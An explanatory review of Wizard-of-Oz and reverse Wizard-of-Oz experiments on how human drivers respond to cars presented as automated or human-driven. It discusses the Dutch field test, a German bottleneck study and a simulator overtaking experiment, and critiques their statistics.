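# Wizard-of-Oz and reverse Wizard-of-Oz experiments on how drivers react to automated vehicles

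## What are Wizard-of-Oz and reverse Wizard-of-Oz experiments, and why use them on drivers?

An automated vehicle (AV) is one in which a computer system, rather than a human driver, controls the steering and speed. AVs share public roads with human-driven vehicles (HDVs), which traffic engineers call mixed traffic. Researchers have closely studied the people who ride in AVs and the pedestrians who cross in front of them, but have paid less attention to the people driving other cars. One question is whether those drivers follow an AV more closely than they would an HDV, or pull out in front of it sooner. Many of the experiments on this question involve deceiving participants about whether a person is driving. In a Wizard-of-Oz experiment, a person secretly drives a car that participants take for an AV. In a reverse Wizard-of-Oz experiment, participants in a driving simulator encounter a pre-programmed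 car that they believe a person is driving.

The straightforward alternative is to watch how ordinary drivers react to a real AV on the road, but researchers have had trouble getting one for years. *Evaluating Interactions with Non-existing Automated Vehicles* (Habibovic, Andersson and colleagues, 2016) reported that highly automated test vehicles were rare, that independent researchers had limited access to them, and that a working prototype took a lot of time and effort to develop. *Human Driving Behavior when Interacting with Automated Vehicles* (Reddy, 2025), a dissertation from Delft University of Technology, still found very little data on encounters between AVs and human-driven vehicles, and Reddy had to collect new data. The law has also restricted road tests. *Wizard of Oz design for testing automated driving on public roads* (Streubel, 2020) noted that tests in the European Union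 then needed special permission under tight constraints, and that the US states with legislation required a safety driver.

A researcher who has an AV still has to keep people from getting hurt. To learn how small a gap a driver will take in front of an oncoming car, the researcher has to offer some gaps that are too small. *Ozone* (2026), a paper on shared data for transport research, gives expense and danger as the reasons driving simulation has become a core platform for studies of driver behaviour. Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov (2025), in *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers*, likewise presume that risk and complexity have kept most work on drivers and AVs in the simulator.

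These experiments also make encounters easier to repeat. A competent AV reacts to the cars around it, so it might brake for a participant who edges forward but drive on when the next one hangs back. The two participants would then be responding to different AV behavior. A hidden driver told to hold 40 km/h gives every participant nearly the same encounter, and a program that replays one approach fifty times is even more consistent.

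### From typewriters to cars

The name "Wizard of Oz" comes from L. Frank Baum's 1900 children's book, in which an ordinary man behind a curtain works the controls that produce a terrifying wizard. *The Wizard of Oz* (Green and Wei-Haas, 1985) traces the experimental method to 1975 and the Johns Hopkins laboratory of Alphonse Chapanis, a founder of human-factors research, where people first called it the "experimenter in the loop technique". In an early demonstration at IBM, John Gould and colleagues used the method to study a typewriter that took dictation, which nobody could yet build. Participants spoke into a microphone, a skilled typist in another room typed what they said, and the words appeared on the participants' screen as if a machine had recognised them.

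Kelley (2018), in *Wizard of Oz (WoZ)*, recalls coining the phrase around 1980, while writing a dissertation under Chapanis on a computer calendar that accepted typed English. At first Kelley sat behind a curtain and did all the interpreting that the program could not yet do. As the program improved, Kelley stepped in less and less, until it ran unaided. The finished software then made it possible to judge whether the imitation had been a fair one. Most experiments with cars lack this check, because the person at the wheel stands in for a system that nobody in the study is building.

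In a Wizard-of-Oz experiment, a person called the wizard secretly produces the behaviour that participants attribute to a machine. Car researchers first used the method to study speech and gesture controls, and later the driving itself, according to Habibovic and colleagues. Kelley mentions a supposedly automated pizza-delivery truck whose human driver sat hidden in a box over the passenger seat. Some studies outside driving relax the secrecy and tell participants about the wizard. A study of how drivers treat an AV cannot easily do this, because it is studying what the driver believes about the car.

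### Riding in the fake AV, or meeting it on the road

In most Wizard-of-Oz studies with cars, the participant rides in the supposedly automated car. For *Do you trust me?*, Britten, Johns and colleagues (2023) fitted a Ford Edge with a second steering wheel and pedals at the rear passenger seat, and an experimenter drove from there while the participant sat in the driver's seat. Participants knew that someone behind them had controls, but were told these were for emergencies and for helping the automation if needed. In *Understanding Driver-Automated Vehicle Interactions Through Wizard of Oz Design Improvisation*, Mok, Sirkin and colleagues (2015) used a simulator in which two wizards controlled the car's driving and audio. *Designing for Dignity while Driving* (2025), a paper on blind and low-vision passengers, describes other set-ups, including a people-mover with a large screen that hid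 the driver and a car with an unconnected steering wheel for the passenger. Researchers use these studies to learn whether people trust the car, what they do with their free hands, and how well they take over when prompted.

In the other use of the method, the participant is outside the supposedly automated car. Habibovic and colleagues tested pedestrians this way. They hid the real steering wheel of a right-hand-drive Volvo and put a dummy wheel on the left, where a Swedish pedestrian would look for the driver. The person on the left could then read a newspaper while the car rolled towards the crossing. *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles* (Soni, Reddy and colleagues, 2022) studied drivers instead. Participants drove their own cars along a quiet road in the Netherlands and met a test car that a professional driver always controlled. To make the test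 car look like an AV, the researchers added a fake roof sensor and a "Self-driving" sticker, and the professional held the wheel low to hide his hands.

Only experiments of this last kind, in which the participant drives one car and meets another, are directly relevant to how AVs change the behaviour of the traffic around them. They are hard to find because some papers use "driver" to mean the person sitting in the automated car. Mok and colleagues do this when they write of "driver-automated vehicle interactions", as do Habibovic and colleagues in two of their three case studies.

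The two situations are very different for participants. An occupant spends minutes or hours with the system, feels every movement of the car, and has a personal stake in how well it drives. The driver of another car may see it through a windscreen for ten seconds, and can judge it only by how it looks, how it moves and what they were told beforehand. This is why Soni and colleagues had the test car approach at only 40 km/h and showed participants pictures of both versions in advance.

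### The reverse design

In a driving simulator, a human-driven car is harder to provide than an automated one, because a computer already controls all the other traffic. A reverse Wizard-of-Oz design avoids the need for a second human driver. Scarì and colleagues define it as a set-up that deceives participants into thinking that a human drives a vehicle that is actually pre-programmed.

For *In the driver's mind*, Mohammad, Farah and Zgonnikov (2024) had participants in a driving simulator repeatedly decide whether to overtake a slow car on a rural road with another car coming towards them. In one of two sessions, the experimenter sat in the same room at a second steering wheel and screen, which were not connected to anything, and pretended to drive the oncoming car. On the participant's screen, the "human-driven" car had an animated figure at the wheel and lacked the roof-mounted laser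 sensor (LiDAR) that marked the automated one. The same set of programmed manoeuvres controlled the oncoming car in both sessions.

| Design | What participants believe | What controls the car | Usual setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wizard-of-Oz | A computer system is driving | A person, hidden or disguised | A real car on a test track or quiet road |
| Reverse Wizard-of-Oz | A person is driving | A program written in advance | A driving simulator |

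Each row describes only the deceptive half of an experiment. In the other half, Soni and colleagues removed the sticker and sensor and let the professional drive as a visible human, while Mohammad and colleagues presented their programmed car as an AV. Calling that car an AV is accurate only in a limited sense, because it follows a set course and does not respond to what the participant does, whereas an AV on a real road has to. Scarì and colleagues therefore object that neither design exposes drivers to the way an actual AV behaves.

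Simulators and field tests each have advantages. Reddy, who used both, writes that simulators are safe, give researchers control and let them vary traffic conditions cheaply, while field tests may be more valid because the driving is real.

### Behavioural adaptation

Researchers run these experiments because of behavioural adaptation, a phenomenon that road-safety researchers knew about long before AVs. The usual definition comes from the OECD's *Behavioural Adaptations to Changes in the Road Transport System* (1990), in which an international expert group reviewed what happens after safety improvements to roads and vehicles. The report defines it as behaviours that may occur "following the introduction of changes to the road–vehicle–user system" and that the initiators of the change did not intend (quoted in Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios, *Behavioural adaptation in Advanced Driver Assistance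 Systems (ADAS) use*, 2026).

Anti-lock brakes are their classic example. The brakes help a driver keep control in a hard stop, but drivers who had them began to follow the car in front more closely, which offset part of the added safety. The definition also covers unintended behaviour that isn't harmful, but researchers have concentrated on the harmful cases because those reduce the benefits expected from a new system.

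Drivers adapt to anti-lock brakes in their own cars, but with AVs they may also adapt to equipment in somebody else's car. A driver who believes that an AV always monitors the road and brakes in time may feel more comfortable cutting in front of it than in front of a human driver who might be texting. The OECD definition covers this case even though the driver's own car and the road have not changed, because it refers to changes in the whole system of roads, vehicles and users.

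Soni and colleagues point out that various studies predicting the benefits of AVs implicitly assumed that human drivers would go on driving as before. The Dutch road-safety institute SWOV, summarising *Driver behavioural adaptations to simulated automated vehicles* (2023), describes how this assumption gets into the models. Researchers often estimate the effects of AVs with traffic microsimulation, a computer model that moves each vehicle separately according to rules. They give AVs and human drivers different rules, then raise the share of AVs to estimate the effects on flow and safety. The rules for human drivers generally stay the same as that share rises. If real drivers change their behaviour as the mix changes, the forecast will be wrong, and researchers can't tell from the simulation by how much.

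### What the experiments measure

Researchers quantify such changes with a few measures of everyday driving that traffic engineers already use.

Gap acceptance is the decision whether to go in front of an approaching vehicle. A driver waiting to turn out of a side street makes this decision for every car that comes along the main road. Reddy singles it out because it affects traffic flow, both on the road the driver joins and in the queue behind the driver.

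The critical gap is the smallest gap, in seconds, that a driver would accept. If a driver in a side street lets gaps of three and four seconds go by and then pulls out into one of six, the critical gap is somewhere between four and six seconds, but we can't tell exactly where from those three decisions. Soni and colleagues measured it directly by having participants watch the test car approach and, without pulling out, lower a hand when they judged it was no longer safe to do so. At 40 km/h a car covers about 11 metres a second, so a participant who lowered the hand one second later was willing to let the car come about 11 metres nearer.

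Time to arrival is the time an approaching vehicle needs to reach the driver at its current speed. Someone waiting at a junction or kerb estimates it by eye. It equals distance divided by speed, so a car 100 metres away arrives in 7.2 seconds at 50 km/h and in 4.5 seconds at 80 km/h. When two cars are moving towards each other, as in overtaking, their speeds add up. Mohammad and colleagues made the oncoming car appear either 240 or 280 metres away, with a time to arrival of either 6 or 10 seconds. Their participants were driving at about 45 km/h, so the oncoming car had to travel at roughly 120 km/h to cover the 280 metres in 6 seconds, but at only about 40 km/h for 240 metres in 10 seconds. Varying distance and time separately let the experimenters estimate how much each affected the decision to overtake.

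Time headway is the time between one vehicle and the next passing the same point in the same direction. A driver can check it by counting from the moment the car ahead passes a lamp post. At 60 km/h, a headway of 1.5 seconds puts the front of one car 25 metres behind the front of the other. Forecasts of road capacity depend directly on headway. A lane in which a car passes every 2 seconds carries 1,800 cars an hour, and one in which a car passes every 1.5 seconds carries 2,400. At the shorter headway, each driver has half a second less to notice that the car in front is braking.

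Any of these measures can shift when an AV comes along, because of what the driver thinks the car is or what the car does. A label is anything that indicates to participants who or what controls the other vehicle, such as a briefing, a sticker, a fake sensor or an experimenter at a steering wheel that doesn't work. A label effect is the change in a driver's behaviour that the label alone causes, with the other vehicle's motion held the same, as when a driver pulls out early because of a "Self-driving" sticker. A behaviour effect is the change that the other vehicle's motion causes, with the label held the same, as when a driver pulls out early because the approaching car has begun to slow down.

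## How do drivers treat a human-driven car presented as automated?

Soni and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of labelling a car as automated in a test on a Dutch road in July 2020. They kept the car, its driver and its speeds the same. Later authors have cited the result as confirmation that drivers take advantage of automated vehicles, but the experiment cannot confirm this.

### Ten runs with the same Prius

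The participants were 18 men, all experienced drivers. Twelve held a master's degree or a doctorate, and twelve worked in science, technology or engineering. The researchers had recruited them to drive from one place to another and meet different vehicles on the way, and did not mention AVs until the day of the experiment. Each man drove his own car because of COVID-19 restrictions. The road was a straight 3 km stretch near Rozenburg, with one lane in each direction and a car park at either end. The speed limit was 60 km/h, and traffic was about 30 vehicles an hour.

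The test car was a Toyota Prius. Between runs, the team took it out of the participant's sight to fit or remove the fake sensor and sticker. The professional driver kept his hands low when the car was presented as an AV, but he was visible in both conditions, so participants saw an "AV" with someone in the driver's seat.

Each man made ten runs. The first was a practice run with the undisguised Prius. The other nine came in random order, three with the human-driven version and six with the "AV". Before the last three "AV" runs, the participant read a short text that either praised or criticised the car's abilities.

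Each run covered gap acceptance, car following and overtaking. The participant waited in the car park as the Prius approached from his right, in the far lane, at a steady 40 km/h, and he lowered a hand to signal his critical gap. After the Prius passed, he pulled out and followed it for about a kilometre at up to 60 km/h. Near a tower halfway along the road, the Prius slowed to 40 km/h at one of three points chosen at random. Nobody had told the participant to overtake, but the slow car gave him a reason to, and he had about 800 metres to do it.

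The researchers compared seven measures:

| Measure | Main source of the data | "AV" compared with human-driven car |
|---|---|---|
| Critical gap | Hand gesture on film, GPS | Smaller |
| Headway while following | GPS | No significant difference |
| Headway when pulling out to overtake | Video | No significant difference |
| Sideways distance while overtaking | Laser sensor | No significant difference |
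| Relative speed while overtaking | GPS | No significant difference |
| Time taken to overtake | Video | No significant difference |
| Headway on returning to the lane | Video | Shorter |

### Smaller gaps in front of the "AV"

The clearest result is that participants' critical gaps were smaller when the Prius looked like an AV, meaning they were willing to let it come closer (p = 0.001). The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the label had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when it is below 0.05. Soni and colleagues ranked participants by how much their gap changed and tested whether the changes mostly went in one direction. If they compared one pair of averages per man, as their chart suggests, the result (Z = −3.419) means that at least 15 of the 18 had smaller gaps for the "AV", so the difference did not come from just a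 few bold drivers.

The paper lists 69 valid critical gaps for the human-driven Prius, but eighteen men with three runs each could have given only 54, so the analysis must have included the practice run. That run always used the undisguised Prius and was always the participant's first attempt at an unfamiliar task. If people are cautious on their first try, including it makes the gaps for the human-driven car look larger.

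A second comparison partly addresses this concern. The researchers also compared the human-driven runs with only those "AV" runs that came before the participant had read anything about the car, and again found smaller gaps for the "AV". Because the order was randomised, those early "AV" runs would on average have come slightly sooner in the session than the human-driven ones, even with the practice run included. A slow decline in caution over the ten runs therefore can't explain the result, though a sharp drop after the first run still could.

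The statistics for this second comparison also look too strong. The reported Z is −5.232, but with 18 pairs the test can't produce a Z beyond about ±3.7. The researchers must have entered several runs per man as separate pairs. One man's answers tend to resemble each other, so treating them as independent overstates the evidence.

When following the Prius, about half the participants kept a longer headway behind the "AV" and about half a shorter one, with no significant difference overall (p = 0.722). The Prius's average speed was nearly the same in both conditions, at 52.3 km/h as a human-driven car and 53.4 km/h as an "AV". Imprecise measurement makes the null result for headway less informative. Each GPS unit was accurate only to about 4 metres, or more than a quarter of a second at those speeds, and each headway depended on two units. Soni and colleagues suggest that imprecise GPS and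 an undemanding road may explain why they did not find the shorter headways that earlier studies had reported.

Participants moved back into the lane closer in front of the "AV" than in front of the human-driven car after overtaking, the only difference among five overtaking measures. The paper reports this difference as significant, but the averages it gives in the text are for another comparison. Headway on returning to the lane averaged 1.7 seconds in the runs without information and 1.3 seconds in the "AV" runs after participants had read the positive text (p = 0.007), or about 19 and 14 metres at 40 km/h. These averages show how participants drove after reading a reassuring message, rather than the effect of the sticker and sensor.

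### What the written information did

The researchers randomly assigned two texts about the car. Nine men read that it "tends to avoid risks by driving very safely", detected everything around it and accurately predicted what other road users would do. Eight read that it "cannot always fully detect its environment" and that this sometimes led to unsafe situations. One man read neither text because of a technical fault.

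These were the average critical gaps in front of the "AV":

| Text | Before reading | After reading | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (9 men) | 8.82 s | 7.59 s | −1.23 s |
| Negative (8 men) | 6.72 s | 6.54 s | −0.18 s |

The critical gap shrank by 1.23 seconds among drivers who read the positive text and by 0.18 seconds among those who read the negative one. Some of this may be due to practice. If practice affects both groups equally, subtracting one change from the other removes its effect, and the positive text reduced the gap by 1.05 seconds more than the negative text did. At 40 km/h, drivers who had read the positive text would therefore let the car come about 12 metres closer, beyond any change in the other group.

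Twelve metres would matter at a real junction, but the evidence for the effect is weak. The two groups' critical gaps did not differ significantly either before or after reading (p = 0.112 for both comparisons). Soni and colleagues did find a significant drop between the runs just before and just after the positive text (p = 0.042), and no significant drop for the negative text (p = 0.310). But a significant change in one small group and a non-significant change in another don't establish that the two changes differ. The researchers would have needed to test the 1.05-second difference itself, and they report no such test.

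The groups' gaps also differed by 2.10 seconds before they had read anything, which is twice the size of the supposed effect. A group that starts with unusually large gaps will tend to move back towards the average whatever it reads. Even at the end, the men who had been assured of the car's safety wanted a gap of 7.59 seconds, compared with 6.54 for those warned about its failings. The researchers had expected the negative group to be more cautious from the start, because a questionnaire on driving style classed six of its eight members as less aggressive drivers. They attributed the opposite result to the small size of the groups.

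The text's effect is also hard to isolate because participants always read it before their last three "AV" runs, when they had already met the Prius several times, and no group read a neutral text at the same point. Among participants who followed the Prius for a while before overtaking it, headway on returning to the lane tended to fall over successive encounters with the "AV" (r = −0.509, where −1 would be a perfect downward relationship). The same familiarity may explain part of the fall from 1.7 to 1.3 seconds. However, the men who read the negative text had just as much practice and showed no significant change in that headway, which is some evidence that the text had an effect.

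Another weakness of the critical gap measure is that participants only lowered a hand in a parked car. They risked no collision by misjudging the gap and could not get away sooner by accepting a shorter one. In the overtaking test, participants actually overtook at speed, so the 0.4-second reduction in headway is better evidence about driving, even though it rests on just 18 valid observations from the positive group.

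Participants' answers help explain why the negative text had so little effect. They told the researchers that they felt safe because somebody was sitting in the Prius and could take over. They also thought the road was too simple for an AV to get into trouble, with its clear markings, light traffic and July sunshine. These answers suggest that they took "AV" to mean an automated system with a human backup. They might have reacted differently to the same warning if the driver's seat had been empty.

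### In front of the car and behind it

In both situations where Soni and colleagues found a difference, the participant was in front of the Prius, or was judging whether to pull out in front of it, and would have depended on it to keep a safe distance. When he followed it or drew alongside, he had to keep that distance himself. The researchers therefore propose that drivers adapt mainly in the AV's "forward field of view", because they expect the AV to take more of the responsibility there.

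The overtaking data fit this idea quite well. The researchers measured headway from video both when the participant pulled out from behind the Prius and when he moved back in ahead of it. The label made a significant difference only when he moved back in. Since both measurements used the same method, differences in measurement quality can't easily explain the contrast.

Car-following is a poorer test because those headways came from the less accurate GPS. The researchers also appear to have arrived at the pattern after seeing that two of the seven measures differed. A pattern found this way needs a new experiment to confirm it. Reddy, who co-wrote the field study, later weakened the claim because drivers in one of Reddy's simulator experiments were willing to stop closer behind a car that looked like an AV than behind a human-driven one. Reddy describes a stronger tendency to adapt in front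 of AVs and allows that smaller changes can happen elsewhere.

### Were the drivers exploiting the AV?

Soni and colleagues infer from smaller gaps and shorter headways that drivers may exploit the defensive driving of AVs, pushing in ahead of them and counting on them to brake. They therefore expect more abrupt merging in front of AVs. They call this exploitation only "potential", but others have dropped that qualifier. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026), an analysis of how drivers cut in ahead of real Waymo cars, lists the Dutch experiment as a field confirmation of purposeful exploitation. It also reports that the experiment found shorter following headways, but the experiment tested for these and found none. The shorter headway was the one drivers left in front of the Prius after overtaking it.

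Exploitation means gaining something at the AV's expense, and it's hard to see what these participants gained. Lowering a hand later saved no time, and moving back into the lane a few metres sooner saved little on a road with a car every two minutes. The researchers did not report that anyone forced the Prius to brake. Participants did show they were comfortable with a smaller margin in front of the "AV". Exploitation would require that, but so would several more innocent explanations.

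Alhuraish and colleagues call one of these explanations "implicit recalibration" in the same paper. A driver who believes that an AV brakes smoothly and reliably will see less risk in a given gap, and so will accept a smaller one without meaning to take advantage of the AV. In the Dutch experiment, this belief would have had to come from outside the study, because the Prius held its speed as it approached and never gave way. The distinction matters in practice because a driver who simply feels safer may become more careful after a near miss, whereas one who is exploiting the AV has learned that it will stop.

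The trust ratings don't settle the question. Participants rated the Prius after each run, and they trusted the "AV" no more than the human-driven version (p = 0.977). If they had accepted smaller gaps because they believed the AV had superior abilities, they might have rated it higher. Ratings did rise after the positive text, from 7.9 to 8.4. Drivers who reported more trust also accepted smaller gaps in front of the car, which the researchers count in favour of exploitation. But this relationship was nearly as strong for the human-driven Prius, so it apparently doesn't depend on whether the car is presented as automated. Among the more aggressive drivers, the correlation was −0.343 for the "AV" and −0.326 for the human-driven car. Only the first was significant, but it also came from more observations.

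An American experiment on a public freeway tested whether drivers who don't know they are in a study also exploit cars that look automated. It used a research car that looked conventional on some drives and self-driving on others. Nearby drivers stared longer at the "self-driving" version, looked more surprised, sometimes took out a camera, and generally took longer to pass. They did not cut in on it or tailgate it significantly more often. The result doesn't refute the Dutch one, because these drivers had not studied photographs of the car beforehand and met it only once, at freeway speed. But it weakens the assumption that a visible sensor is enough to make ordinary drivers aggressive.

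### Who goes first at a narrow passage?

In the Dutch experiment, participants reacted to the Prius, which followed a fixed speed plan. In *A Real Bottleneck Scenario with a Wizard of Oz Automated Vehicle*, Şahin Ippoliti, Daudrich and colleagues (2023) instead studied an encounter in which both drivers had to work out who would go first. Two parked cars on a German test track left room for only one vehicle between them. The participant and a Volkswagen e-Up approached from opposite sides and arrived at almost the same time, and no rule gave either of them priority.

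The e-Up's driver sat at the wheel in a costume that looked like a car seat, so the car appeared empty. The researchers also added self-driving stickers and mounted a broken Xbox camera on the roof as a fake sensor. The 24 participants, 8 women and 16 men aged 20 to 67, drove their own or their family's cars. None suspected that a person was hidden in the driver's seat, though a few wondered whether the car was remotely controlled or somebody was in the back.

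The car's external display (eHMI), a device that shows other road users an AV's status or intention, was a panel of lights on the radiator grille. In one condition, a white bar repeatedly grew outwards to signal that the car was about to go. In another, two bars moved together and merged in the middle to signal that it was about to slow down. In the third, the panel stayed dark. The experimenter explained the patterns beforehand. Each participant met each condition three times, for a total of 216 encounters, most of them at only 10 to 12 km/h.

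| Display | Participant went first | Participant waited |
|---|---|---|
| Intends to go | 19 of 72 (26%) | 53 of 72 (74%) |
| Off | 32 of 72 (44%) | 40 of 72 (56%) |
| Intends to slow down | 64 of 72 (89%) | 8 of 72 (11%) |

Both displays significantly changed participants' decisions compared with the dark panel. The odds of going first were about ten times as high when the e-Up signalled that it would slow down, and less than half as high when it signalled that it would go. In ratings given after each encounter, participants judged the car more considerate when it signalled that it would slow down. Their trust in it did not change significantly, possibly because the questionnaire was written mainly for people riding in an AV.

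The lights can't be credited with all of this, because the hidden driver also drove differently in each condition. She held her speed and approached assertively when the panel showed that she would go, drove defensively when it showed that she would slow down, and did something in between when it was dark. A participant who waited could have been responding to the lights, her driving or both, and the interviews suggest both. About half the reasons participants gave for going ahead of the slowing car involved the display (35 of 70), and nearly a third involved how the car moved or where it was (22 of 70). When the panel was dark, participants relied mostly on speed, distance and position in the lane. They expected a car in the middle of the road to come through and one keeping to the right to wait.

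Participants thought they were dealing with an AV in every encounter, and Şahin Ippoliti and colleagues did not include a condition with a visible human driver. We therefore can't tell whether the AV label made people go first more or less often than they would have against an ordinary e-Up driven in the same three styles.

The interviews bear more directly on whether drivers exploit AVs than anything in the Dutch data. Of the 23 reasons participants gave for going first even though the e-Up had signalled that it would go, 8 were that they wanted to test what the car could do. Once, the participant and the hidden driver both crept forward to see who would give in. Twice, the participant changed their mind and insisted on going first when the hidden driver was already in the narrow passage, so she had to reverse out. Some participants went first when the panel was dark because they assumed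 that an AV without a display would behave defensively.

This put real pressure on the other car, and it worked, but drivers might not do the same on an ordinary street. Nine of the 24 said they had trusted the car from the beginning because nothing dangerous could happen in a controlled test, and a person who believes that may feel free to be curious. The wizard also encouraged them by choosing to reverse out of the passage, where an automated system might have stopped or kept going.

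Afterwards, the researchers asked participants what an AV should do when nobody clearly has priority. Eleven wanted it to always give way to humans, and the other 13 wanted it to communicate and adapt to the person in front of it. One participant argued that AVs should insist on their right of way, because otherwise people would take advantage of them.

### Other field tests with drivers

Other researchers have also used displays to study drivers on real roads and tracks. Portouli, Nathanael and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of external HMI for automated vehicles (AVs) on drivers' ability*, had 40 drivers meet an oncoming car presented as an AV at a four-way junction, where both vehicles were to turn left at the same time. For half of the drivers, the car had a display signalling that it would yield. These drivers kept a higher speed and finished the turn sooner. Both groups also met a conventional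 car, as a check that they were comparable, and treated it alike, which makes it more likely that the display caused the difference. The main finding is again about the display, rather than about whether drivers treat AVs differently from human drivers.

Studies in real traffic have had less striking results. *eHMI on the Vehicle or on the Infrastructure?* (Lingam, de Winter and colleagues, 2024) reviews an earlier trial of displays on shuttles in ordinary traffic, in which drivers responded less than the researchers had anticipated. The shuttle's position and speed probably mattered more to them than the displays. Mercedes-Benz has since run tests on public roads in the United States and Germany with lamps that show when a car is in Level 3 mode, in which the system drives but a person must take over on request. *ADS Marker Lamps* (Betz, Bohn and colleagues, 2025) reports that switching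 the lamps on did not impede traffic or cause other road users unnecessary risk. Betz, Bohn and their colleagues work for Mercedes-Benz, which has an interest in getting the lamps approved.

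## How do drivers treat a pre-programmed car when told that a person is driving it?

In the field tests, a person always drove the supposed AV. In the overtaking experiment by Mohammad and colleagues, a program always controlled the oncoming car, but the experimenter pretended to drive it in one of the two sessions. On average, participants overtook about as often in both sessions. Yang Li and colleagues got a similar result with cars meeting at a narrow passage. Neither experiment detected an effect of what participants were told about the driver, but neither rules out a small effect, or larger effects that differ from person to person and cancel out in the average.

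### Thirty people and an oncoming car

The 30 participants were aged 18 to 35, half of them women, and had held a driving licence for 5.6 years on average. They drove a simulator with a steering wheel and a 65-inch screen. At the start of each trial, the participant's car followed another on cruise control along a straight two-lane road, while three cars passed close together in the opposite lane to prevent early overtaking. After a beep, the participant had full control, and the car in front slowed from 60 to 45 km/h over four seconds to give them a reason to overtake. The oncoming car appeared when the participant steered out to look, and they either overtook or dropped back.

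The researchers varied the distance at which the oncoming car appeared (240 or 280 metres), its time to arrival (6 or 10 seconds), whether it was presented as an AV or as human-driven, and whether it then held its speed, braked gently or braked hard. When it braked, it slowed for two seconds, at 2.5 m/s² for gentle braking or 5 m/s² for hard braking, then returned to its original speed over another two seconds. The researchers called these brief decelerations "nudges" and wanted to know whether an AV could use them to signal that it was safe to overtake.

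This 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 design has 24 combinations. Each participant met every combination five times, so 30 people made about 3,600 decisions. The researchers also included a few trials in which the oncoming car was only two seconds away, to stop participants from overtaking every time without looking, but left these out of the analysis. After further exclusions, such as trials that ended in a collision, 3,438 decisions remained.

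### What the null result allows

Mohammad and colleagues used logistic regression, which estimates how much each factor changes the log-odds of overtaking. The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of overtaking divided by the chance of staying behind, so they are zero when the two are equally likely. A positive coefficient means that the factor made overtaking more likely.

| Factor | Coefficient | Standard error | p |
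|---|---|---|---|
| About 20 m more distance | 0.96 | 0.04 | < 0.001 |
| About 2 s more time to arrival | 0.58 | 0.04 | < 0.001 |
| Higher speed of participant's car (one standard deviation) | 0.50 | 0.06 | < 0.001 |
| Brief braking (two strengths) | 0.06 and 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.58 and 0.51 |
| "Human-driven" instead of "AV" | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| Second session instead of first | −0.12 | 0.12 | 0.30 |

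Participants clearly took the gap into account. Moving the oncoming car from 240 to 280 metres away added about 1.9 to the log-odds of overtaking, enough to raise the chance from 28% to 72%. The "human" label added 0.12, so participants overtook slightly more often when they thought a person was driving, but a difference this small could easily be chance.

The 95% confidence interval, which extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate, runs from about −0.12 to 0.36. For a driver with an even chance of overtaking, the experiment therefore does not rule out that the "human" label lowered that chance by up to 3 percentage points or raised it by up to 9.

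If drivers exploited AVs, they would overtake more often in front of an "AV" than a "human", and the coefficient would be negative. The interval includes only small negative effects, equivalent at most to having the oncoming car about 2.5 metres further away. It also includes larger positive effects, so drivers could have been wary enough of the "AV" to treat it as though it were up to 7.5 metres nearer. The experiment is therefore better evidence against exploitation than against mild wariness, at least among young drivers in a simulator.

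The researchers had predicted that drivers would treat the two cars alike, and they describe the result as in line with that hypothesis. But failing to find a difference doesn't show that there is none. To show that, they would have needed an equivalence test, in which researchers choose beforehand the largest difference they would consider negligible and then test whether the data rule out anything larger. The effect in this experiment could be as large as nine percentage points, so it would have failed the test with a limit of five points and passed with a limit of ten.

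Mohammad and colleagues detected no effect of vehicle type on the group as a whole, but they found substantial individual differences in how it affected participants. If one driver is bolder in front of an AV and another is more careful, their reactions cancel out in the average but would still matter when either driver met an AV on the road.

The label also had no clear effect on how long participants took to decide (p = 0.50). It may have affected the timing of overtaking and of staying behind differently (p = 0.046), but this is weak evidence because it was one of 13 tests in the same analysis.

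### Why did the braking make no difference?

The null result for braking is more surprising than the one for the label, because the oncoming car actually behaved differently. Hard braking slowed it by 36 km/h, so the slowest oncoming cars, which were travelling at only about 40 km/h, almost stopped in the road before speeding up again. Participants were still no more likely to overtake.

Earlier experiments had found that drivers do respond to what an oncoming car does, but Mohammad and colleagues point out that the cars in two of those experiments were only 50 and 80 metres away. At 240 metres or more, drivers may be unable to see such a brief change of speed, or the simulator's screen may have been too coarse to show it. The researchers can't tell which explanation is right. They add that their participants were of an age at which people may take more risks in simulators, perhaps because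 they play video games, so they may have paid less attention to the oncoming car's movements.

At that distance, the roof sensor and the animated driver must both have been tiny on the screen when participants had to decide. To tell who was driving, participants probably relied more on knowing which session they were in and on seeing the experimenter at the other steering wheel.

### A model of the decision

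Mohammad and colleagues also modelled mathematically how drivers decide whether to overtake. They used a drift-diffusion model, which psychologists developed to explain both what people choose and how long they take. In the model, evidence for overtaking raises a running score, evidence for staying behind lowers it, and the driver decides when the score reaches an upper or lower limit.

The rate at which the evidence pushes the score is called the drift. It depends on the time to arrival, T, in seconds, and the distance, D, in metres. With the values that best fitted the data, the formula is:

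drift = 0.05 × (T + 0.52 × D − 148)

The evidence favours overtaking if T + 0.52 × D is above 148 and staying behind if it is below, so 148 works like a critical gap that combines time and distance.

If the oncoming car appears 280 metres away with a time to arrival of 10 seconds, the drift is 0.05 × (10 + 145.6 − 148), or 0.38 a second towards overtaking. One second later, if neither car has changed speed, the distance is 252 metres and the time to arrival is 9 seconds, so the drift is −0.40, towards staying behind. Even with the largest gap in the experiment, the drift was towards overtaking for only about half a second.

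Random noise, representing the driver's imperfect perception, also moves the score up and down, so the same person can overtake in one trial and stay behind in the next even when the gaps are identical. In the fitted model, the driver overtakes if the score reaches 1.4 and stays behind if it reaches −1.4. These limits are called decision boundaries. The model also adds about half a second for seeing the car and moving the hands and feet, which isn't part of weighing the evidence.

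Drivers who were already going faster were more likely to overtake, so the researchers gave the score a starting bias that depends on the participant's own speed. The fitted score starts at about 0.3 at 45 km/h and about 0.6 at 60 km/h. The faster driver therefore needs less evidence to overtake and more to stay behind.

The researchers compared four versions of the model. The boundaries either stayed fixed or moved closer together as the gap shrank, to represent growing urgency. The starting point was either the same for everyone or depended on speed. The version with fixed boundaries and a speed-dependent start reproduced all ten patterns the researchers had identified in their data, while the other three reproduced four, seven and nine. It also fitted data from an earlier overtaking experiment better than the version the team had previously preferred.

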